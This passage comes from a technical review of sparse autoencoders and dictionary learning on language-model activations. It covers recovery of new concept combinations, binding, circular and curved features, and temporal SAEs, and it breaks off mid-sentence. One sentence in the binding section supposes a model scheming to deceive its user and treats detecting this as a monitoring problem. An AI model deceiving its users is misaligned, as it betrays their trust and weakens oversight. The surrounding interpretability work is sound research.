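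FISTA with the true dictionary got about 97% of the new combinations right at every size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also report two different minimums for its MCC, computed from activations. They give 0.95 when describing the sweep, which plots familiar combinations, and 0.83 in the conclusion, which concerns new ones. These could be separate measurements, but the paper does not explain the difference. Both are well above the 0.2–0.5 at which SAEs levelled off in a related test, even when the activations had plenty of dimensions.

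When the true dictionary is unavailable, DL-FISTA learns one by alternating between coding each input with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, whereas SAEs did worse on new ones. At 10,000 concepts, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3.

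That last result may reflect the amount of data more than the number of concepts. The sweep used 5,000 training inputs, so at 10,000 concepts each concept appeared only about five times. In a separate test with 100 concepts, DL-FISTA had an MCC of about 0.5 when each concept appeared about ten times and 0.98 when each appeared about 100 times. Researchers train SAEs on language models with far more data than this. A lack of data is less likely to explain the SAEs' low scores in the 100-concept test, where ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at 0.35–0.45 even with 100,000 inputs and the JumpReLU SAE got worse as the data grew.

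### Encoder or dictionary

To find the source of the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced their encoders with FISTA. Recovery hardly changed for most SAEs, with an MCC of about 0.15–0.4 either way, which suggests that the encoder was not the main problem. DL-FISTA reached 0.75–0.95 where it learned a good dictionary. At 5,000 concepts, a better choice of $\lambda$ raised the MCC for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, but the true dictionary gave about 0.95. Rescaling the learned directions made no difference because they had roughly the right length but pointed the wrong way.

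TopK was an exception at 100 concepts. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations with this dictionary. Yet only about half of the latents that the TopK encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to be the weaker part in this case. Five further rounds of dictionary learning raised the MCC to 0.94, which took about 50 rounds from a random start. An SAE can therefore at least provide a useful starting point for dictionary learning.

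The abstract that Barin-Pacela and colleagues published in the conference proceedings in August 2026 attributes SAEs' poor results on new combinations mainly to the amortisation gap, and reports that per-sample inference substantially improves those results even with an SAE's dictionary. The updated text of the paper instead attributes the poor results to the dictionary. The frozen-decoder results support the updated explanation for most of the SAEs tested, and the earlier one for TopK at small scale.

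The two explanations are also less separate than the test suggests, because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes during training, so a weak encoder can lead to a bad dictionary. Replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't fix that dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues found some evidence for such an effect in synthetic data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features. When they replaced the usual encoder with one that had a hidden layer, the learned dictionary matched the true one about 10% better. Sparse coding, which uses per-sample inference throughout training, improved the match by a similar amount. Even with the true dictionary provided, the encoder with a hidden layer had an MCC nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and per-sample optimisation did best.

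A stronger encoder is not enough if the training data contains only some of the combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder in their three-concept example. Recovery became nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE encoded every instance of the withheld pair as one of the training pairs.

Missing combinations could also harm the dictionary. Peng and colleagues prove that if the data cover every combination of features, any efficient alternative to the true dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents. This guarantee does not apply when combinations are missing. But DL-FISTA learned a good dictionary for 100 concepts from the same incomplete data as the SAEs, so the missing combinations cannot fully explain why the SAEs failed.

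### When a single pass is enough

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive conditions under which a simple encoder recovers the features. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. They show that the true feature directions are an optimal solution for certain symmetrical arrangements of features, but the strengths the SAE returns can still be wrong. In one example, three features, such as "French", "law" and "cooking", have directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

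The encoder is only partly responsible for this, because with three features active in two dimensions, the activation no longer determines the strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. Any method that finds the sparsest non-negative code would therefore return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which is closer but also wrong.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the features if three conditions hold:

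- the features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one;
- the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features;
- no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

The first condition makes interference harmless, because a feature that appears alone can only push the other latents below zero. But it also excludes combinations, which need at least two features. The third condition is just as restrictive, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such directions. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore have no more than 8,192 features. The absence of a sparsity penalty is also a problem, because low reconstruction error alone does not favor the true directions. Two latents per axis, one for positive values and one for negative values, reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the features are.

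One proposal for less sparse features is a reweighted SAE, whose loss gives less weight to activation coordinates that mix many features. It treats higher variance in a coordinate as a sign of less mixing. On Pythia-160M, reweighting raised the average score for how well a description of a latent predicts its activity from 76.1% to 79.8%, with gains at all 12 layers. However, latents that are easier to describe do not necessarily match the model's features better. The method also assumes that some coordinates mix fewer features than others, and there is little reason to expect this in the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning.

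### Per-sample coding on language models

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether more powerful encoders find patterns that are harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o describe 500 GPT-2 small latents from each method and predict where they would fire. The median F1 was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both an ordinary SAE and sparse coding, so a stronger encoder can produce latents that are easier to describe. But sparse coding had recovered features best in the synthetic tests, so the method that recovers features best may not produce the latents that are easiest to describe. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned training held sparse coding back.

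Vompa added learned rounds of refinement to a TopK SAE. On CLIP, a vision model, 16 rounds raised the explained variance of reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.76. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, explained variance barely changed. Replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions raised its loss by 0.13 with 16 rounds, 0.10 with the plain TopK SAE, and 0.04 with matching pursuit. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few extremely strong activations in the language model, which suit a method that removes the largest contribution first.

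Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran DL-FISTA on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. They then trained classifiers on the resulting codes for eight tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review:

| Input to the classifier | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% |
| Original activations (linear probe) | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |

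DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six, though its lead over the probe is less than 0.2 percentage points. These results show that per-sample coding works with a dictionary of realistic size, but not that it handles new combinations better, because the training and test texts contain the same kinds of combinations. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues leave building one to future work.

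## Binding, circles and curves: structure that single directions miss

A list of active latents can be correct and still leave out how the concepts fit together. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a model scheming to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user scheming to deceive the model. The difference matters for monitoring AI systems, and detecting it requires binding, the assignment of each concept to its role or object. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, also seem to need several directions at once.

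### Keeping a red square apart from a blue square

If a model represents a scene by adding one direction each for red, blue, square and circle, a red square beside a blue circle gets the same representation as a blue square beside a red circle. To distinguish the two scenes, the model must also store which color goes with which shape. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding information as information about which objects are present, which a list of features does not supply. In this example, it is one bit if the two scenes are equally likely. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways a network could store this information and ask what a dictionary would then learn, though they describe their arguments as conjectural.

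One way is to transform each object's vector with a matrix for its role before adding. If $x$ is the first object and $y$ the second, the activation is

$$r = Ax + By$$

The first scene now contains $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{blue}$, and the second contains $A\,\text{blue}$ and $B\,\text{red}$. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{red}$ are nearly perpendicular, so an SAE would learn separate latents for "red in the first object" and "red in the second object". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echoes. With echoes, the list of active latents determines the scene, but the dictionary is twice as large and nothing in it shows that the two "red" latents represent the same colour.

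Echoes could also mislead someone trying to change a model's behaviour. Suppose each token's activation contains a direction $v$ for toxic content in the current word and $Av$ for toxic content in the previous word. A probe trained on activations at harmless final words would find only $Av$. If $v$ affects the model's next-word prediction more than $Av$ does, subtracting $Av$ will have little effect, even though the probe predicts toxicity well.

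A network could also multiply concepts together. In a tensor product, the vector for a red square is the table of all products between the entries of "red" and those of "square". Let "red" and "square" both be (1, 0), each in its own space, and let "blue" and "circle" be (0, 1). The two scenes are then

$$\text{red square, blue circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue square, red circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

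Multiplying a scene by the "square" vector returns the colour of the square, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. An SAE would need a direction for each combination in this encoding, so the combination latents that look like errors under a plain sum would be correct. However, this requires a large number of latents, and Wattenberg and Viégas point out that many combinations would be too rare for an SAE to learn. The problem is smaller when one factor is a fixed role, such as "subject". Multiplying by a fixed vector is a linear operation, so the tensor product then amounts to one matrix per role, and the dictionary needs only one latent per word-role pair.

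Finally, a network can attach matching tags to different tokens. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", the tokens "cup" and "blue" would share one tag, and "bowl" and "green" another. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with showing that language models use such tags. The tags need only differ from each other, so Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that dictionary learning may find nothing useful in them. Later studies suggest a more regular scheme, in which the tags encode order, such as "second item", whatever the item is. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a common finding. An SAE might well learn a latent for "second item", but no single latent would represent "the bowl is green", so a reader would have to match latents across tokens.

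### Binding in language models

Order tags work less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", asking who loves pie. The activation at the last token was then replaced with one from another text, chosen so that each possible retrieval method would give a different answer. In lists of 20 groups, order determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the models relied more on the queried word's partner in the text or on a direct pointer to the answer. A simulation that combined all three methods agreed with the models' next-token probabilities 95% of the time. The order signal was also blurred in the middle, with errors clustering around the right position, so a latent for "tenth item" might also respond to the ninth and eleventh.

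Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found something close to echoes. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B as it processed descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. At the end of a sentence, the probes could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's, from largely separate directions (the two sets of probe weights had a correlation of 0.11). Wattenberg and Viégas had hoped that a single linear transformation would match up echoes and so help to organise a dictionary. Bogdan and Lindsey's results make a simple rotation unlikely, because the traits most alike in one set were often not the most alike in the other (a correlation of 0.34).

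The model used the directions for the previous character to answer "who came after Alice?". It apparently didn't use them to answer "who is tall?", although they contained that answer too. A latent for "the previous character is tall" could therefore be accurate but have no effect on the model's answer to the second question.

These experiments used probes and interventions, so they show what an SAE would have to find but don't test whether it does. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tests SAEs more directly, on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Its 77 occupations and five verbs give 159 pairs of word and role, such as "actor as subject". The score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't.

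| SAE | Three language models | Three embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 94–98% | 73–93% |
| Built from a tensor-product model, one latent per pair | 95–100% | 99.5–100% |

The SAEs built from a tensor-product model also captured 96% of the variance on average, so a dictionary of pairs can describe these activations well. The ordinary SAEs' scores are harder to interpret. If the comparison sentences are a random sample, a latent that fires on "actor" in either role would score about 99% on "actor as subject", because only about one comparison sentence in 77 has the actor as its object. The test therefore measures how well latents match words much more than how well they match roles.

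Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a sparse dictionary preserves roles, though their dictionary was not an SAE. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary: the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token. They described each activation as a sparse sum of these directions and trained probes to detect whether a person in the sentence was the agent or the patient of the verb. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the probes were almost perfect on the full activations but did worse on the sparse sums than on a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This is expected if the dictionary has the same "doctor" direction whether the doctor is agent or patient. An SAE can learn role-specific directions, and it usually captures far more of the variance than the 6–7% this dictionary captures, so it may not lose roles in the same way.

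A latent that fires in only one role may be the result of sharding rather than an echo. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes sharding as latents with almost the same decoder direction firing in different contexts, such as different syntactic roles. Unlike echo latents, whose different decoder directions keep the binding in the reconstruction, sharded latents add almost the same direction in each role. Their contribution to the reconstruction therefore does not distinguish the roles, even if their labels do. There is also some evidence that the whole set of active latents is a poor guide to meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that changes in the set did not match people's sense of how much the meaning had changed.

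In image models, the right unit may be the object. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied CLIP, which represents each image or caption as a single vector. For scenes with two objects, the sum of one vector per object captured 75–92% of the variance. But they found no simple rule that produces an object's vector from its colour and shape, so a dictionary would have to learn CLIP's objects case by case. When they trained small models from scratch on enough combinations, the models learned a reusable rule based on multiplying concepts and could bind concepts in objects absent from the training data.

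### Days of the week on a circle

Binding concerns relations between concepts, but a single concept can also have more structure than one direction can represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude vary roughly independently, so they are two features. A dog's breed splits into directions that never occur together, one for each breed. A position on a circle has two coordinates that depend on each other and are usually both non-zero, so it cannot be split either way.

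Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. These were among the few groups they could interpret, and they do not know whether other such features are rare or just harder to recognise.

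They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Nearly all the information the models used about the starting day was therefore in two dimensions. The plane found with the SAE worked almost as well in Mistral 7B as one fitted with labels, and it worked much better two layers earlier. A circle alone doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 has one too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

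It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations for weekdays in tens of thousands of web text excerpts also clustered near the seven points, with few in between.

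If the model has only seven weekday states, an SAE dictionary with one latent per day can identify each of them exactly. But such a list leaves out the order of the days, in which Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and the experiments on weekday arithmetic suggest that the model uses this arrangement.

### Tiling a curve

For features that really are continuous, an SAE has to choose between describing the whole curve and describing pieces of it. Latents cannot be negative, so covering the plane of a circle exactly takes at least three of them, with two active at most points. A sparsity penalty favors a larger number of latents, each responsible for a short arc, with only one active at a time. This is called tiling. For a circle of radius 1, the average squared error with $n$ evenly spaced latents is

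$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

This gives 0.18 for four latents, 0.05 for eight and 0.006 for 24.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on a toy circle and found that adding tiles lowered the loss slightly. It warns that an SAE may keep adding tiles to a common manifold (a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of representing rarer features. By the formula above, going from eight to 24 tiles lowers the loss by about 0.044 on each input that contains the circle, or 0.003 per added latent. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 1 whenever that feature appears. The extra tiles therefore reduce the average loss more if the circle is more than about 360 times as common as the missing feature. Words in ordinary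 text differ in frequency by much more than that. If weekdays occupy only seven points, however, seven latents already reconstruct them exactly, and adding more would not improve the reconstruction.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, the same small group of latents is active at every point and spans the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers a different piece of the manifold. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, helices and other shapes, TopK SAEs shattered the manifolds when $k$ was low, captured them at intermediate values and diluted them when $k$ was high.

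Bhalla and colleagues then trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, including JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and examined manifolds for concepts such as temperature, colour and year. Their results point to dilution, since reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. On the manifold for years, some latents fired every ten years, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who found only the latent for years ending in 7 would have no reason to suspect that it was part of a timeline.

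Tiling may explain two other problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different points and reconstruct it equally well, so their latents will not match. Strengthening one tile tends to push the activation off the curve instead of along it, which may be why steering with single latents often works poorly.

### Each encoder fits some shapes and not others

Whether a latent can pick out one piece of a manifold, or any other cluster of activations, depends on the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the region in which a latent can fire for each type of SAE. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which mostly depends on the activation's direction.

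Suppose "cool", "warm" and "hot" lie at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). No flat boundary separates "warm" from both of the others, so no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can activate only for "warm". A latent in a TopK SAE without offsets cannot either, because all three points lie in the same direction and produce the same ranking of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed the problem on two-dimensional clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both.

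TopK is also limited because it uses the same number of latents on every input. In another experiment, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded its number of dimensions, so a $k$ large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster wasted latents on the 6-dimensional one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster, but latents for different clusters often fired together when the codes were less sparse.

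The researchers also designed an SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. It gives each latent a reference point and compares the activation's distance to all of these points. The latents' strengths sum to 1, and any number of latents can be active. In the example, a reference point at (2, 0) would be closest to "warm", and SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. But it relies on distance to separate concepts, and its latents can become too specialised. Hindupur and colleagues also tested it only on concepts that exclude one another. Distance to a reference point depends on everything in the activation, so SpaDE may work less well when "warm" appears together with many unrelated concepts, as it would in a language model. They argue that the choice of SAE should depend on the geometry of the concepts one is looking for, and do not present SpaDE as the best design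 in general.

### Putting the tiles back together

Defenders of SAEs can reply that tiling a manifold with many latents loses little if those latents can be grouped afterwards. When an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must together preserve the manifold's shape, and Engels and colleagues found circles in groups of ordinary SAE latents.

The difficulty is to find the right groups without knowing the manifold in advance. Engels and colleagues compared decoder directions, but tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that jointly span a plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

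$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct relation between latents $i$ and $j$ after accounting for the others. $J_{ij}$ is positive for latents that capture a manifold together and strongly negative for latents that tile it, replacing one another. Both are signs that the latents belong together.

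The researchers compared methods in a small test on nine latents, using labels to choose the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity between decoder directions did not. Without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias from an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. It also found a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

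Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the statistics less clear. A negative $J_{ij}$ is also ambiguous, because latents such as "dog" and "bird" may exclude each other as separate categories, so one still has to check whether the reconstructed points form a curve. The method also would not necessarily reunite echo latents such as "red in the first object" and "red in the second object", because these can fire in any combination.

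An alternative is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) does this for image models with block-sparse featurizers, which switch directions on or off in blocks. These featurizers described activations more compactly than dictionaries of single directions, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. For faces, positions within the block corresponded to parts such as the nose and the eyes.

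## Features whose activity or effect depends on context

"Context dependence" can mean three things for an SAE. A latent's activity may depend on the surrounding text, so that it fires on the word "cell" in a botany textbook but not in a prison memoir. Its effect may also depend on the text, so that removing it changes the model's predictions differently in different sentences. Or the model may build a new representation while processing a prompt, such as the layout of a map that exists only in that prompt.

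### One phrase in two texts

The phrase "cell wall" can appear in a botany textbook or a prison memoir. Suppose the activation at each word is the sum of a word direction and a topic direction, and all four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Two different sets of four latents can then reconstruct all four activations exactly. The first set has one latent for each word and one for each topic, with two active at a time. The second has one latent for each combination, such as "cell in botany", with one active at a time. As with the coloured shapes, the L1 penalty favours the combinations. Detecting whether a text is about plants then requires finding a separate latent for every word.

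The combinations hide that the topic stays the same from one word to the next. Using this consistency would not lower a standard SAE's loss, because the loss treats each token's activation as an independent draw. Shuffling the token activations from both texts together would leave the loss unchanged.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, add a term to the loss that links neighbouring tokens. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level information. As in the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE, these latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. They should also be similar on adjacent tokens of one text and different between texts. For a batch of $N$ texts, the extra term is

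$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij})}$$

plus a mirror-image term with the roles of the two tokens swapped. Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the high-level latents' strengths at a token in text $i$ and at the preceding token in text $j$.

In the "cell wall" example, suppose there is room for two high-level latents:

| High-level latents | Active on "cell", then "wall" (botany) | Active on "cell", then "wall" (prison) | Extra loss |
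|---|---|---|---|
| One per word | cell, wall | cell, wall | 1.39 |
| One that always fires | same, same | same, same | 1.39 |
| One per topic | botany, botany | prison, prison | 0.63 |

Word latents and topic latents would reconstruct the activations equally well, so the extra term favours topic latents. The comparison between texts also rules out the trivial solution of a latent that never changes. With room for four high-level latents, the SAE might again learn word-topic combinations, because they reconstruct the activations fully without the low-level latents. But real text has far more such combinations than the roughly 3,300 high-level latents in Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs.

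On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one point less than a BatchTopK SAE. Its latents were as easy to describe as theirs. Probes on its latents were better at predicting the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at predicting parts of speech. In steering tests across 30 concepts, strengthening its high-level latents introduced the concept with less damage to the text's coherence.

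When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, most of the strongest high-level latents switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing into the next passage. The researchers suggest that the model retains the earlier context. This is plausible because the encoder receives only the current token's activation, so anything it detects from an earlier passage must have reached that activation through the model's attention.

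The researcher still has to decide how long a high-level feature should last. On Pythia-160m, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 percentage points but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. Smoothness may also be the wrong requirement for some concepts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that latents for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions in a text, so its method trains on the average activation over a whole span instead. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that a temporal SAE still has to reproduce every token's activation, which favours latents for surface details.

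### Letting each latent have its own timescale

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, began by measuring how long features last in ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. After a latent fired, later activations continued to point partly in its decoder direction. This signal faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents. Earlier latent strengths also helped reconstruct later activations, but only if they came from the same document. Even a single latent's activity is therefore not independent across tokens, and some latents persist much longer than others.

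Their SAE learns a persistence $\lambda_j$ for each latent $j$. The decoder does not use the latent's strength $a_{j,t}$ at token $t$ directly. It uses a running average $h_{j,t}$, which moves part of the way towards the current strength at each token:

$$h_{j,t} = h_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1})$$

A single activation loses half its strength in about seven tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and in about 700 tokens at the maximum of 0.999. Most latents learned short timescales, but a small group learned long ones. A probe on the slowest latents predicted a text's current subject nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using subject labels.

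That result needs careful interpretation because the running average is stored outside the model, so a probe could read the subject from it even if the current activation no longer contained the subject. The reconstruction loss discourages the SAE from carrying useless information forward but does not prevent it. The running average also has more non-zero entries than the 20 latents that fire per token, although Luo and colleagues found that reconstruction stayed within the range of ordinary SAEs when they kept only 20 entries.

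### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues make a larger change in a method called Temporal Feature Analysis. They divide each activation $x_t$ into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The predictable and novel parts use the same dictionary $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average over earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code $z_{n,t}$ from the remainder, $x_t - D z_{p,t}$. Only the novel code has to be sparse, so the method assumes independence over time only for new information.

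A proof about sparsity shows that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an SAE that reconstructs them well must activate different latents for some neighbouring points. Two nearly identical activations can therefore have quite different codes.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73–79% of the variance in stories, web text and code, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up 74–80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, while the novel part explained 64–66%. The predictable part therefore seems to be a large component that changes slowly, with most of the differences between tokens in the novel part.

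In 50 generated stories with clear event boundaries, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, whereas standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word. The researchers also used 50 sentences that invite a wrong reading, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Clustering the standard SAE's codes suggested the wrong reading, with "old man" as a unit. The predictable codes linked the words according to the correct reading, and their similarities hardly changed when an unambiguous subject replaced the misleading one ("The sailors man the boat").

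Some of this follows from the design, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same past, and averages over that past will be similar whatever the sentence means. Tokens in the same event are also closer together than tokens in different events. A stricter test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, with and without an event boundary between them. The links between words in the misleading sentences are better evidence of grammar, since smoothing alone would not favour one reading over another.

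The method's predictable code has no limit on how many latents are active, so it does not give a person a short list to read, as an SAE does. Luo and colleagues estimate that its attention layer adds about a billion parameters, compared with about 16,000 for their own method, and report that the larger method reconstructs activations less accurately at the same budget. Training on Llama models also often failed, with the novel part doing all the reconstruction, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK.

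### What a latent detects and what it does

Researchers usually label a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly, so the label describes the latent's activity and may not describe its effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strengthening latents labelled "AI self-disclaimer" produced a contemplative voice in the model Qwen3-1.7B and a collective "we" voice in Gemma-2-2B. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a latent with a stronger statistical link to a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect on it. The paper also found that typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the range of activations that the test prompts produced, so natural text may be a poor guide to what steering will do.

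Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a latent's effect varies between contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, has three steps:

1. Replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the model's scores for all possible next tokens.
2. Remove one active latent from the reconstruction and record the scores again. The difference is the latent's effect in this context.
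3. Repeat this in up to 64 contexts and examine the directions of the effects.

Changing a latent's activation always adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations. Later layers process this change together with the rest of the context, so its final effects can point in many directions across contexts. If they all point the same way, the latent works as a reusable control. The effects may also vary within a few dimensions, or scatter so widely that no simple description fits.

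The researchers studied two groups of latents in three SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Value-like latents help the model recall fixed facts, in this study the country a city is in. Pointer-like latents are active when the model has to follow the prompt, for example by copying a word that came after an earlier occurrence of a phrase or by completing a rule about invented words ("Every storpist is a stopin"). A latent counted as pointer-like only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples overall and on at least 90% of the examples in at least nine out of ten groups of related prompts.

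| | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with enough data to analyse | 10,632 | 239 |
| Effects in one consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| Other low-dimensional effects | 14–36%, depending on the SAE | 3 latents |

The total of 239 counts a latent once for each task that selected it. The pointer-like latents clearly affect the model's performance. In a task where certain words in the prompt determine a label, removing nine of them from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

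Scattered effects can still follow a simple rule. Suppose that removing a copying latent always lowers the score of the correct word by 2 and changes nothing else. Across 64 prompts with 64 different answers, the effects would be mutually perpendicular and span 64 dimensions. The analysis would treat them as diffuse, although the latent has the same function in every prompt. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is consistent with answers that change from prompt to prompt. Their results are strong evidence against using one fixed direction to control copying, but weaker evidence that such latents have no stable function. Measuring each effect relative to the correct answer could test whether they have one.

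Consistent directions were very rare even among the value-like latents. This is harder to explain in this way, since removing "France" might be expected to have similar effects wherever the model names a country. The study covers one layer of one small model, and most of the latents analysed fitted none of its categories or only the diffuse one, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. If effects do vary this much, it would help to know in advance which latents are predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looks for warning signs in the dictionary itself, such as how closely a latent's decoder direction resembles those of its neighbours.

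### Overlap as a sign of computation

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that part of the context dependence is already present in the activation. For example, "surprise" contributes to joy when it occurs with "birthday" and to anxiety with "diagnosis". On this view, the overlap between feature directions may encode such relations, whereas the usual account of superposition treats the overlap as interference.

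To test this, Claflin trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B and added a second network to predict what the SAE missed. One part of this network is linear in the latents' strengths $f_i$. The other depends on products of pairs:

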